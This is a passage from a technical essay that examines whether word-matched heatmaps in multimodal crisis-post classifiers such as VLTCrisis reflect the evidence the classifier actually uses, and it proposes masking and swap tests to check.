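Even when the text and image have the same label, they may not match. In more than half of the 8,079 remaining pairs, the shared label is "not humanitarian", which could cover a joke about the storm posted with a photo of someone's lunch. Another 1,753 pairs share the catch-all category "other relevant information". In the other 2,049 pairs, or 11% of the original images, the text and image share a specific humanitarian category.

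Ofli and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the text and images of social media posts correspond strongly, since they sometimes contradict each other. They suggested developing classifiers that can also learn from pairs whose text and image have different labels, and CrisisNLP offers a version of the data that includes these pairs. But later work still excludes them. *Differential Attention for Multimodal Crisis Event Analysis* (2025) keeps only pairs with identical labels. Nguyen and colleagues do the same, so the accuracy they report for VLTCrisis covers only such pairs.

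### VLTCrisis's own check

Nguyen and colleagues support their assumption with ratings from two vision-language models, Qwen-VL and LLaVA. They asked each model whether a post's text describes or aligns with its image, on a scale from 1 (no alignment) to 5 (perfect alignment). Qwen-VL's scores averaged 4.1 and LLaVA's averaged 3.8. The two models gave the same score in 62% of cases and were at most one point apart in 98%.

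But the filter had already removed 55% of the pairs from their dataset, so the ratings describe posts selected for agreement. They are useful evidence that pairs with equal labels usually have related content as well, but they don't measure how often text and image match in unfiltered crisis posts.

The averages also don't show how many pairs scored badly. An average of 4.1 could mean that nearly every pair got a 4, or that 78% got a 5 and 22% got a 1. The agreement between the models doesn't show that they used the photos, because two models that ignored the photos could agree just as well. Suppose one gave every pair a 4, and the other gave a 4 to a random 80% of pairs and a 3 to the rest. Their averages would be 4.0 and 3.8, they would never be more than one point apart, and they would match exactly 80% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues do not report rating the same texts with photos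 from other posts, which would have shown whether the scores drop when the photo is wrong.

Models of this kind may also not judge the relation well. In *Image-Text Relation Prediction for Multilingual Tweets*, Rikters and Marrese-Taylor (2025) tested whether five small open models could tell if a tweet's image showed what its text mentioned. On 450 general tweets, two LLaVA-NeXT models matched the human label 67% and 65% of the time, and Qwen2-VL 59%. Always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Llama 3.2 did best of the five on tweets about food and worst on general tweets, so good results on one kind of post may not carry over to another. These models date from 2024 and are not the exact versions Nguyen and colleagues used. Newer ones may well do better, but they would need checking against human judgements of crisis posts.

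### How people judge the relation

Asking people about the whole pair avoids the problems of comparing separate labels. Sosea, Sirbu and colleagues (2021), in *Using the Image-Text Relationship to Improve Multimodal Disaster Tweet Classification*, did this for a dataset called DisRel. They started with 122,000 posts about disasters in 2017 and used classifiers to keep the 16,000 in which the text or the image seemed informative. Crowd workers then sorted a sample of 5,000 into three classes:

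- **Similar:** text and image have the same focus, and one covers at least part of what the other shows or says. In one example, both are about a tree that fell on a house.
- **Complementary:** text and image are related but have a different focus. In one example, the text gives the number of victims at a school destroyed by an earthquake, and the photo shows the relief work there.
- **Unrelated:** text and image share no information, and neither helps to understand the other.

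The workers labeled 3,135 posts as similar, 1,451 as complementary and 184 as unrelated. Sosea and colleagues dropped another 223 because the votes were tied. They conclude that the text and image of informative disaster posts are rarely unrelated. That seems right, but it doesn't mean the photo usually shows what the text says. In the school example, no part of the photo shows the number of victims, and the text doesn't mention the relief work.

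After Sosea and colleagues rejected 55% of the workers as unreliable, the remaining workers' agreement was still only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels have since changed, and *Relationship Analysis of Image-Text Pair in SNS Posts* (Nabeoka, Duan and Ma, 2025) reports 2,919 similar, 1,781 complementary and 291 unrelated posts in the second version of DisRel.

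One of Nabeoka and colleagues' examples of an unrelated pair shows how fragile the distinction is. The text is "Over 4 days w/o power since #Irma. Going old school now!!" and the photo shows laundry. They describe the text as being about going to school, but it more naturally means that the poster has no electricity and is doing the washing by hand, in which case the photo illustrates the text very well.

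*Categorizing and Inferring the Relationship between the Text and Image* (Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro, 2019) studies tweets in general, using 4,471 that users in the United States wrote in 2016. Workers judged whether each tweet's image shows anything that the text's content words mention and whether the image adds to the tweet's meaning.

| | Image adds meaning | Image adds no meaning |
|---|---|---|
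| Image shows something the text mentions | 18.5% | 21.9% |
| Image shows nothing the text mentions | 25.6% | 33.8% |

The bottom row includes comments and feelings about the photo, such as the single word "Awesome!", so many of its pairs belong together. Annotators agreed less on whether the image shows what the text mentions (alpha 0.46) than on whether it adds meaning (0.71). The first question is harder partly because it can require outside knowledge, such as what a singer named in the text looks like.

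Rikters, Marrese-Taylor and Vīksna (2024), in *Annotations for Exploring Food Tweets From Multiple Aspects*, applied the same scheme to 812 Latvian tweets about food. In 688 of them, the image showed something that the text mentioned. One of the exceptions has a photo of an angry-looking cat on a chair with the text "Eat breakfast! Well, eat, eat!!!" The text makes sense as the cat's thoughts but doesn't mention a cat.

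In *Integrating Text and Image*, Kruk, Lubin and colleagues (2019) separated literal content from intended meaning in Instagram posts. They describe a photo of a mother feeding her baby, captioned "My new small business needs a lot of tender loving care". The photo and caption have minimal literal overlap, but the photo strengthens the caption's message. They judged the literal overlap to be minimal in 372 of 1,104 posts, but found only 115 in which image and text conveyed opposing meanings. They chose posts by hashtag and account to get a variety of purposes, so these shares do not represent Instagram as a whole.

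Text and images also differ in how well each predicts the label alone. On the filtered crisis posts, Ofli and colleagues reached an F1 score of 76.3 for humanitarian categories from images and 67.7 from texts. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) found the reverse for emotions in posts from several platforms, with scores of 0.30 from images and 0.50 from texts. Using both gave 0.51, and replacing the photos with random ones still gave 0.50. A photo can therefore fit its text and still contribute almost nothing to the predicted label, though these models may have combined the two poorly.

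### The rate depends on the posts and the question

| Posts | What counts as a mismatch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General tweets (Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro) | Image shows nothing the text mentions | 59% |
| Latvian food tweets (Rikters and colleagues) | Image shows nothing the text mentions | 15% |
| Crisis tweets (Ofli and colleagues) | Different humanitarian categories | 55% |
| Crisis tweets (Ofli and colleagues) | Only one of the two is informative | 30% |
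| Disaster tweets, second version of DisRel (Nabeoka and colleagues) | Complementary or unrelated | 42% |
| Disaster tweets, second version of DisRel (Nabeoka and colleagues) | Unrelated | 6% |
| Instagram posts (Kruk and colleagues) | Little literal overlap | 34% |
| Instagram posts (Kruk and colleagues) | Meanings pull in opposite directions | 10% |

The same question gave 59% for general tweets and 15% for food tweets, probably because people who write about a meal often photograph it. For the same disaster tweets, the mismatch rate is seven times as high if complementary pairs count as mismatches.

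Researchers who filter their data also have to choose how to define disagreement. *Leveraging Textual-Cues for Enhancing Multimodal Sentiment Analysis by Object Recognition* (2026) removed tweets that paired positive text with a negative image, or the reverse, but did not treat positive text with a neutral image as a conflict. A filter as strict as the one for CrisisMMD would have removed those pairs too.

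A transferred heatmap depends on the photo showing what the marked words describe. Vempala and Preoţiuc-Pietro's question comes closest to testing this, but a match with any content word is enough. A photo of intact homes would count as a match for the post about Hurricane Maria because the text mentions homes. The mismatch rate for the marked words should therefore be at least as high as the rate found with that question.

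None of these studies measured that rate for crisis posts. Annotators could measure it by sampling CrisisMMD before filtering and checking each post's marked words against its photo. Until then, the DisRel figures suggest that completely unrelated photos are rare in informative disaster posts, but that the photo has a different focus from the text in roughly a third or more of them.

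## What a transferred heatmap shows when text and image diverge

When the text and photo carry different evidence, the patches that best match the chosen words may have little to do with the label. The patches the map highlights depend on how the text and photo differ.

### The text names something the photo does not show

In one post that Sosea and colleagues class as unrelated, the text is about frustrated residents and reopening after Hurricane Irma, but the photo shows a flooded area with no residents. If the rationale is "frustrated residents", the heatmap should be dark.

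Suppose the photo includes some houses, and "residents" has a similarity of 0.2 to the houses and 0.1 to the water. With a cut-off of 0.3, the whole photo would stay dark, but any method that forces each word to match something would highlight the houses. A reader might take them as the evidence that people were affected. The flood, the most useful information in the photo, would get the lowest scores.

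A similar problem arises when the text describes something missing. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples of infrastructure damage, the text reports 100,000 homes without power. A power cut is hard to see in a daytime photo, but "homes" matches any house, so the heatmap could highlight undamaged houses as evidence of damage.

In VLTCrisis, such a match also affects the classification, because the second ViLT would receive an image with the houses clear and the flood blurred.

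### The photo shows evidence the text omits

Alam and colleagues included "vehicle damage" among the categories crowd workers could use to label posts in CrisisMMD. The workers never chose it for a text, but they did for images from several disasters, including the California wildfires and Hurricane Harvey. Each text could have only one category, so some texts may still mention a wrecked car in passing.

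Someone might post a photo of burnt-out cars with the text "Santa Rosa this morning. Stay safe, everyone". A classifier that sees the whole post may predict "infrastructure damage", which now includes vehicle damage, entirely because of the cars. But the score table only has rows for words in the text, such as "Santa Rosa" and "safe", so the map might highlight a street sign instead. If a car were highlighted, it would be because it happened to match "safe" slightly better than the rest of the photo did.

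In VLTCrisis, by contrast, if the map misses the cars, the second ViLT gets them blurred and may no longer predict damage. The map would then show fairly accurately which parts of the image the final classifier received unblurred, but the blurring would have removed the classifier's best evidence.

### Text and photo contradict each other

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) includes an example that pairs a text describing a gray, overcast sky with a photo of a clear blue one. The word "sky" matches the upper part of the photo well, even though that part contradicts the text.

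Suppose a crisis post has the text "The bridge in our town has collapsed" and a photo of the bridge still standing. The patches on the bridge match the word "bridge" much better than the patches on the river do, so the heatmap could be bright on the intact bridge and appear to confirm the text.

A transferred heatmap is likely to highlight patches that contradict the text often, because a photo can only contradict a text if both are about the same thing. The contradicting patches therefore tend to show what the text names. An alignment score has no separate value for a patch that shows the opposite of what the text says. The word "collapsed" should score low on an intact bridge, but taking the maximum over the words keeps only the high score for "bridge".

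### The meaning comes from the combination

Memes, which are images with short text laid over them, often have a meaning that neither part has alone. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the harmless text "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when it is laid over a harmless picture of a skunk.

Kiela and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 memes around this effect. Where possible, they paired each hateful meme with harmless versions that change only the image or only the text. The skunk example has one of each:

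| Text | Image | Effect | Likely match between words and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love the way you smell today" | Skunk | Insulting | "Smell" suits the skunk |
| "love the way you smell today" | Roses | Harmless | "Smell" suits the roses |
| "skunks have a very particular smell" | Skunk | Harmless | "Skunks" names the animal |

The heatmaps for the first two memes could look much alike, with a bright area on the thing that smells. The words and image probably match best in the third meme, although it is harmless. *Detecting Hate Speech in Multi-modal Memes* (2020) notes that most of the hateful memes in this dataset become harmless if the text simply describes the image. A close match between words and image may therefore suggest that a meme is harmless, at least in a dataset built this way.

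Highlighting the skunk makes sense, since the insult depends on it. But a heatmap gives the skunk a single number, while its effect on the label depends on the text. Another of Kiela and colleagues' examples puts "look how many people love you" on a picture of a tumbleweed. The heatmap may not highlight the tumbleweed, because it matters as a sign that nobody is there, and nothing in the picture matches "people".

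The label of an ordinary post can also depend on the text paired with its photo. *MARMOT* (Wu and Mebane, 2021) classifies tweets about problems in the 2016 US election. One tweet pairs the text "Done and done #vote" with a photo of an "I Voted" sticker, so it counts as a report of voting without trouble. If the text instead described problems at the polling station, the post would get a different label, even with the same photo. The word "vote" would match the sticker equally well in both posts.

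### Similarity is not influence

A short calculation shows why even a perfect match can be irrelevant to the label. Take a simple classifier that adds up contributions from the text and from each patch:

label score = text contribution + sum over patches j of (w · v_j)

Here v_j is the embedding of patch j, and w is the list of weights the classifier learned for the label. Removing patch j lowers the score by exactly w · v_j, so this is the patch's influence. If all embeddings have length one, the patch's similarity to a word with embedding t is t · v_j. Influence therefore depends on w and similarity on t, and these two lists need not match.

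Suppose each embedding has two entries, one for how much the patch looks like a roof and one for how much rubble it shows. The embedding of the word "roofs" is (1, 0). The classifier has learned to recognise "infrastructure damage" by rubble alone, so w is (0, 1).

| Patch | Embedding | Similarity to "roofs" | Influence on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact roof | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Torn roof edge | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
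| Rubble | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The heatmap ranks the patches in exactly the wrong order. The intact roof matches the word perfectly, but the classifier gives no weight to the only direction in which the roof's embedding points. If w were (−0.5, 1), the intact roof would count against the label and still be the brightest patch.

The distinction also matters in real classifiers, which have many more entries and are more complex. Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, built a meme classifier on CLIP. They argue that a model should not assume a meme's text describes the image, as a caption would. One version multiplies each entry of the image embedding by the matching entry of the text embedding. Adding up these products would give the dot product, the usual basis for similarity, but the classifier instead receives them separately and learns how to weight each one.

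The version that uses products of the two embeddings reached an AUROC of 85.8, compared with 83.8 for the best version that concatenated them. An AUROC of 50 is equivalent to guessing, and 100 means that every hateful meme scores higher than every harmless one. A single similarity score would discard differences between the products that the classifier can use.

In VLTCrisis, Nguyen and colleagues predict the label from an embedding that summarizes the whole post, but compute the heatmap from the final embeddings of the patches. The layer that outputs the label doesn't use those patch embeddings. The patches affect the label only through earlier layers, where the summary embedding draws on them.

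### How a word can raise a patch's score

In a single-stream encoder such as ViLT, a patch can also come to resemble a word by absorbing some of it. Let t be the word's embedding and v the patch's, both of length one and at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Now suppose that a layer adds half of the word's embedding to the patch's:

v′ = v + ½t

The product t · v′ is 0 + ½ = 0.5, and the length of v′ is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118. The new similarity is 0.5 / 1.118 = 0.45. If t stands for "flood" and v for a patch of dry street, the street now seems to match "flood" fairly well, although its pixels have not changed.

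Word embeddings also include information from patches. If the word's embedding also includes half of the patch's embedding, the similarity rises to 1 / 1.25 = 0.8.

This mixing does not always spoil the map. If all the patches start out equally unlike the word and absorb the same share of it, their scores rise by the same amount, and rescaling removes the increase. The map changes only when some patches absorb more than others. They may do so because they show what the word names, in which case mixing makes a genuine match easier to see, or for unrelated reasons. The final embeddings don't indicate which.

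Adding half of the word is also an arbitrary choice. Adding a tenth would raise the similarity only from 0 to 0.10. Attention adds a transformed version of the word rather than a plain copy, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

At least one measurement confirms that patches can draw on words. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) examined PaliGemma, a language model that lets image patches attend to the text. The average attention from a patch to a text token was 0.00036, compared with 0.00065 from a patch to another patch. These figures do not measure how far the patches' embeddings moved towards the words.

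### Which evidence wins

Researchers have disagreed about whether vision-language models depend more on text or on images, partly because they measured it in different ways.

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, measured how sensitive the predictions of two older models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, were to the text and to the image by adding up the gradients for each. The total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text in VisualBERT, and 4.1 for the image and 3.2 for the text in ViLBERT. They concluded that the image contributes more.

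But Hee and colleagues point out that each model received 100 image regions and an average of 14 words. For VisualBERT, dividing the totals by these numbers gives roughly 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, so a word had more effect on average than a region.

Results from classifiers given only the text or only the image also suggest that the text is more informative. Kiela and colleagues' text-only model reached an AUROC of 69.0, while their better image-only model reached 57.7. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), text-only classifiers also beat image-only ones on two sets of memes. On Kiela and colleagues' memes, the best classifier with only one input had a Macro-F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.80 for a model that used both.

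Current models also seem to go wrong on the combination of text and image. *FBHM* (2026) examined 50 hateful memes that a model had wrongly classified as harmless, hiding parts of them to see what changed the prediction. The combination was the main factor in 27 cases, the text in five and the image in one.

Hee and colleagues also looked at the attention from individual words to image regions. In one meme that uses "dishwasher" as a sexist insult, the word's attention went to the regions showing a woman. Attention in a model trained on memes can therefore link a word to something it doesn't literally describe, which plain similarity would probably miss. However, Hee and colleagues displayed the four attention heads that showed the link best, so it's unclear how typical the example is.

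In another case, VisualBERT classified a harmless meme about goat meat in Islamic countries as hateful. Attention from the word "Islamic" was low across the whole picture, and Hee and colleagues suspect that the bias came from the text alone. A rescaled heatmap for "Islamic" would still have a bright area, wrongly suggesting that the picture was involved.

Memes don't show what a model does when text and image support different answers. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) tested this in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* with pairs such as a photo of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report either what was in the image or what the caption said.

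InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image, losing far more accuracy when they had to report the caption than the image. LLaVA-1.5 often followed the wrong caption on two of the five datasets. Qwen2.5-VL did well on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are very small, it named the object in the image correctly only 34.5% of the time, while it reported the caption correctly 98.3% of the time.

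To find attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that affect the choice, Hua and colleagues then multiplied the output of one head at a time by up to ten. Head 14 in layer 11, a "router" head, generally helped the model report whichever source the question asked about. Head 26 in layer 19 promoted the image's answer regardless of the question, and head 26 in layer 13 promoted the caption's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each head amplified tenfold. Pascal VOC is a set of ordinary photos.

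| Amplified head | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-10, asked about image | CIFAR-10, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image head | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption head | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

Multiplying by ten is a drastic change, so the table is better evidence of what these heads can do than of how much they normally do. Even with the image head amplified, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

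Hua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the image's label and the caption's label from the models' embeddings. On Pascal VOC, both labels remained easy to read after the early layers, whichever one the model was asked to report. Embeddings can therefore contain a clear match for "dog" even when the model answers "cat". A heatmap score computed from the embeddings measures what the model has represented, which is not necessarily what determined its answer.

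Barua and colleagues studied how models weigh the two sources when the question doesn't favour either. They took 2,765 questions for which a text and an image supported different answers, blurred the images and replaced words in the texts with random ones. The answers of four models fitted a simple rule:

preference for the text's answer = prior + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

The preference is measured in log-odds, with positive values favouring the text's answer and negative values favouring the image's. The prior is the preference with neither source present. The evidence from the text, e_T, is how far the text alone shifts the preference, and e_V is the same for the image. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset.

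Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted cases with both damaged. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three models and 69% for the fourth. A rule that followed the more confident source did much worse. The models appear to blend the evidence, so the image can make the decision closer even when the prediction follows the text.

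The rule also helps explain why earlier studies disagreed, since a model can follow the text even when it gives image evidence more weight. Qwen3.5-4B gave text evidence 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of image evidence. But on questions about real-world scenes, the text supplied 2.9 times as much evidence as the image, because it stated the answer while the image needed interpreting. After weighting, the text still contributed 1.9 times as much as the image, and the model leaned towards the text.

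### Why the map cannot show that the image overruled the text

In the sky example, suppose the prior is 0, β_T is 0.7 and β_V is 1. If the text contributes evidence of 3 for "gray" and the photo contributes −2, the total is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1, and the classifier narrowly predicts "gray". If the photo contributed −4 instead, the total would be −1.9 and the classifier would predict "blue". The map for "sky" could be equally bright in both cases, because it depends on how much the patches look like sky, not on which colour the classifier predicts.

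More generally, a heatmap alone can't show which label a classifier predicted. If two classifiers have the same encoder and the same chosen words but opposite final weights, their embeddings are identical, and so are their score tables and heatmaps. They can still predict opposite labels for the same post.

Choosing words that fit the predicted label helps only if the text contains such words. Suppose the text is "All fine here, no damage" and the photo shows a collapsed house. If the classifier follows the photo and predicts "infrastructure damage", no phrase in the text supports that label. A word selector could still pick "damage" out of "no damage". The map might then highlight the ruins, but it would give the false impression that the text also supported the label.

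Gradient-weighted attention depends on the label, so the argument about identical maps doesn't apply to it. But Chefer and colleagues' rule sets negative products to zero. A patch that lowered the label's score therefore looks the same as one that had no effect, and a reader still can't see the conflict.

Research on unexpected images suggests that these hidden patches can be the most important. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradict what a model would predict, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The models gave the answer the image supported in 64% to 82% of the main test cases.

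Vankadaru and DuTell then edited parts of the images. On ten of the eleven models, blurring the contradicting object, adding noise to it or graying it out weakened the image's influence more than doing the same to everything else. Graying out an area of equal size elsewhere had almost no effect. The recent commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also depended on the object. They kept the image's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when they saw only a crop of the object, compared with 30% to 51% when they saw a random crop of the same size.

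If a post's text mentioned a parrot but its photo showed an eagle, the eagle would probably be the best match for "parrot" because it is also a bird. The heatmap would highlight the eagle whether the model answered "eagle" or "parrot". That region would be correct, but a reader would naturally take the highlighting as support for the text.

The same ambiguity arises with numbers. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave models prompts with the wrong number of objects. The models stopped correcting the prompt as the number of objects in the image grew. If there are nine boats in the text and eight in the photo, "boats" matches the same eight boats whether or not the model detects the mistake.

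Raw attention is a better indicator of whether an answer came from the image in some models than in others. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compared answers based on the image with answers based on what the model expected. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the share of attention that certain heads gave to the image was 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the answer came from the image. In PaliGemma, the corresponding heads gave the image 0.5 to 0.9 of their attention in both cases. Even in models where attention differs, the difference is in the total attention to the image, which a rescaled heatmap doesn't show.

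### Where the words are a useful guide

The words can still help when text and photo agree. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' example posts, a man stands by a bridge washed out by Hurricane Maria's rains. VLTCrisis chose the words "a bridge washed out by rains carrying debris" and the label "infrastructure damage". The words name things that are relevant to the label and should appear in the photo, so the patches that match them are a sensible place to look for the image's evidence.

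Vankadaru and DuTell's results give some support to this. When the image agreed with the model's expectation, its evidence reached the answer at about the same depth in the network as in a conflict, and switching off the same attention heads weakened it by a similar amount. If a named object carries the image's evidence in a conflict, it may well do so in agreement too, but they did not repeat the object edits on images that agreed. They also tested three models on yes-or-no questions about natural photos, and turning the object gray mattered about as much as turning everything else gray. A word may therefore point to the right object even though the model also depends heavily on the surroundings.

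People also found VLTCrisis's highlights sensible. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to 60 posts from another dataset about damage and divided the posts between two groups of ten people. In each group, people judged that the highlighted patches matched the chosen words in 83% of their answers. In a separate test on two sets of crisis posts, people who saw only the highlighted parts of the image named the correct class in 66% of cases for one set and 57% for the other. With only the chosen words, the figures were 64% and 60%. The patches were about as informative to people as the words, but neither test shows which patches the classifier used.

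The heatmap in VLTCrisis is easier to defend than one added to a finished classifier, because changing it changes the input to the model's second ViLT. Images also clearly contribute to the model's performance, since Macro-F1 fell from 0.822 to 0.643 without images and to 0.691 without text.

That dependence is real, but it applies to the masked image as a whole. A bright patch was left clear in the classifier's input, but it may not have affected the label. In the post from Santa Rosa, the map would correctly show that the burnt-out cars were blurred, but not that the street sign affected the label.

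## Testing whether the heatmap reflects the classifier's image evidence

We can test whether the street sign affected the label by hiding it and seeing how the prediction changes. Nguyen and colleagues ran a deletion test on VLTCrisis, but they hid the chosen words and the highlighted patches together, so their scores don't measure the effect of the patches alone.

### VLTCrisis's deletion scores

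Removing the rationale meant deleting everything between "Iran" and "by" from the text "Pics from Iran 204 person killed and 1600 injured by #earthquake". For the photo, it meant reversing the usual mask to hide the bright patches and leave the dark ones visible.

Removing the rationale lowered Macro-F1 by 0.514 (comprehensiveness), and keeping only the rationale lowered it by 0.072 (sufficiency). Both are good scores. Nguyen and colleagues compared them with those of RACLC, a text classifier that also learns from marked words, and RNET, an image classifier whose heatmaps come from RISE.

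| Model | Input | Macro-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Share of Macro-F1 lost without the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLTCrisis | Text and image | 0.822 | 0.514 | 0.072 | 63% |
| RACLC | Text | 0.640 | 0.475 | −0.001 | 74% |
| RNET | Image | 0.595 | 0.174 | 0.352 | 29% |

The last column divides comprehensiveness by Macro-F1, because a weaker model's performance cannot drop as far. By this measure, removing the rationale reduced RACLC's performance more than VLTCrisis's.

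Nguyen and colleagues conclude that VLTCrisis is more faithful than RNET and attribute its larger drop to masking "important pixels". But the test also removed words from VLTCrisis's input, and RNET has no text input. A fair comparison of the two heatmaps would mask only image patches in both models.

It is also unclear which score the drops are measured from. If 0.822 is the score on full posts, as the description of a later test suggests, VLTCrisis scored 0.750 on the rationales alone and 0.308 on the rest. The rationale-only version would then score below IncBERT's 0.804. If 0.822 is the score on the rationales, the score on full posts would be 0.894.

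The later test removed the whole text or the whole photo. Blacking out the photo lowered Macro-F1 by 0.179. Hiding only the highlighted patches should lower it no further, unless the classifier does worse with a partly hidden photo than with a black one. With the text in place, the patches could therefore account for at most about a third of the 0.514.

Replacing every word with an asterisk lowered the score by 0.131. The two drops add up to 0.310, well below the joint test's drop of 0.514, even though the joint test left part of the text and part of the photo visible. One possible reason is that text and photo often carry the same evidence in these posts, so the classifier can use either one until both are gone. Another is that the second ViLT was trained only on rationales and performs poorly on the input that remains when they are removed. The published scores aren't enough to tell these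 explanations apart.

### What the human studies measured

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to judge the heatmaps. Ten people tried to name the class of each of 20 photos from VLTCrisis's selections and were right 74% of the time, while ten others using RNET's selections were right 62% of the time. All twenty then compared the two selections for each photo, knowing the correct class but not which method had made which selection, and found VLTCrisis's more helpful in 81% of cases.

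With only 20 photos, the 12-point gap amounts to about two and a half photos' worth of answers. Choosing photos that both models got right also leaves out the mistakes, where a misleading explanation would do the most harm.

VLTCrisis had another advantage unrelated to faithfulness, because it used the text to help select patches, and the text often reveals the class. RNET had only the photo. If the chosen words are "tree uprooted", patches of a fallen tree will help a person guess "infrastructure damage" whether or not the classifier used those patches.

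In the other study, of 60 posts about damage, people judged the labels and the chosen words as well as the patches.

| Question | "Yes" answers, first set | "Yes" answers, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct? | 85% | 72% |
| Do the chosen words support the label? | 82% | 68% |
| Do the highlighted patches match the chosen words? | 83% | 83% |

The patches matched the words equally often in both sets, although people accepted far fewer of the labels in the second set. This is weak evidence because the sets had different posts and different judges, but it is consistent with how VLTCrisis makes the heatmap.

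### Why a match with the words is weak evidence

When people confirm that the highlighted patches match the words, they check only that VLTCrisis built the heatmap as intended. This doesn't test the second ViLT, which classifies the post after the heatmap is finished. The patches and the 83% figure would be the same even if the second ViLT ignored every photo.

In *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) measured how often a text that matches an image well misses what matters to an image classifier. They examined short texts that other methods offer as explanations. One of these methods, Text-To-Concept, chooses the text most similar to the image in CLIP's embedding space. For a photo of a brambling, a kind of finch, it chose phrases about feeding on the ground, which many birds do.

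To test a text, they shift the classifier's internal features slightly in the direction that makes them more similar to the text, then check whether the score of the predicted class rises:

influence of text t = (gradient of the class score) · (direction of t)

Text-To-Concept's top choice had a negative influence in 35% to 49% of cases, depending on the classifier. In those cases, the text that best matched the image pointed towards a lower score for the class it was meant to explain. Random texts had a negative influence in 62% to 86% of cases, so choosing texts by similarity helps somewhat. The texts chosen by Yamauchi and colleagues' method had a negative influence in at most 4% of cases, which is expected because the method selects texts by this same influence.

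The measurement is indirect because it relies on a learned mapping between the classifier's features and CLIP's, and it applies to whole images rather than patches. Still, a failure rate of a third or more is high for explanations that all describe the image reasonably well.

### How joint masking can hide a bad heatmap

A heatmap can score well in VLTCrisis's kind of test and still be wrong. In an invented example, a post reads "The storm wrecked so many homes here", and its photo shows a row of intact houses with a heap of rubble at the left edge. The chosen words are "wrecked so many homes", and the heatmap highlights the intact houses because they match "homes". But the classifier relies mainly on the text and partly on the rubble.

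| What is hidden | Probability of "infrastructure damage" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – |
| Chosen words and highlighted patches | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Chosen words only | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Highlighted patches only | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Random patches of the same total area (average) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Rubble only | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.66, and if the chosen words and highlighted patches alone give a probability of 0.86, sufficiency is 0.04. The words cause almost all of the effect behind these excellent-looking scores. Hiding just the highlighted patches lowers the probability by only 0.01, less than hiding random patches, which sometimes cover the rubble. The rubble did influence the prediction, but the heatmap left it dark.

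A small drop in probability when the highlighted area is hidden doesn't always mean that the heatmap is wrong. Suppose the photo shows roofless houses and the heatmap correctly highlights them. The classifier's probability is 0.90 with the text and photo together, 0.88 with the text alone, and 0.87 with the photo alone. Hiding the houses lowers the probability only to 0.88, because the text is enough to support the prediction. If the text is already hidden, hiding the houses might lower it from 0.87 to 0.30.

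Patch masking should therefore run twice, once with the text visible and once with the words hidden, changing only the photo within each run. The heatmap of intact houses fails both times. With the words hidden, masking the patches it highlights lowers the probability only from 0.26 to 0.24.

### A test procedure

A fuller test would combine masking with swaps of the text and the photo.

| Test | Change | Expected result if the heatmap is faithful |
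|---|---|---|
| Patch masking | Hide the highlighted patches and keep the text | The label becomes clearly less probable |
| Random control | Hide the same area elsewhere and keep the text | The probability falls less |
| Text swap | Keep the photo and replace the text | The map changes only where the patches' effects change too |
| Image swap | Keep the text and replace the photo | The prediction depends on what the new photo shows, and the map is dark if the new photo has no effect |
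| Absent object | Make a map for a word that names nothing in the photo | The map is dark |
| Separate reporting | Repeat the tests on agreeing and diverging posts | Highlighted patches matter more than random ones in both groups |

A patch-masking test of VLTCrisis should mask the input of the second ViLT. Masking patches in the first ViLT's input could change which words it selects, so the text would no longer stay fixed.

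*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a similar test for image classifiers. It finds the region that matches each explanation, then deletes it from the photo or inserts it into a blank image. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that hiding a snake's body also hides its scaly texture, so the test can't show which of the two the classifier used. Likewise, a successful test of the patches for "roofs" would show that the classifier used those patches, but not whether it used them because they show roofs.

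The test should record probabilities as well as labels. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked vision-language models whether a photo contained a certain object, then blacked out that object and asked again. On one benchmark, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original photos and 90% of the altered ones. Blacking out the object weakened the models' preference for "yes", but often not enough to change the answer. Blacking out a box around the object lowered the 90% to 74%, so the surroundings and the outline also carried evidence.

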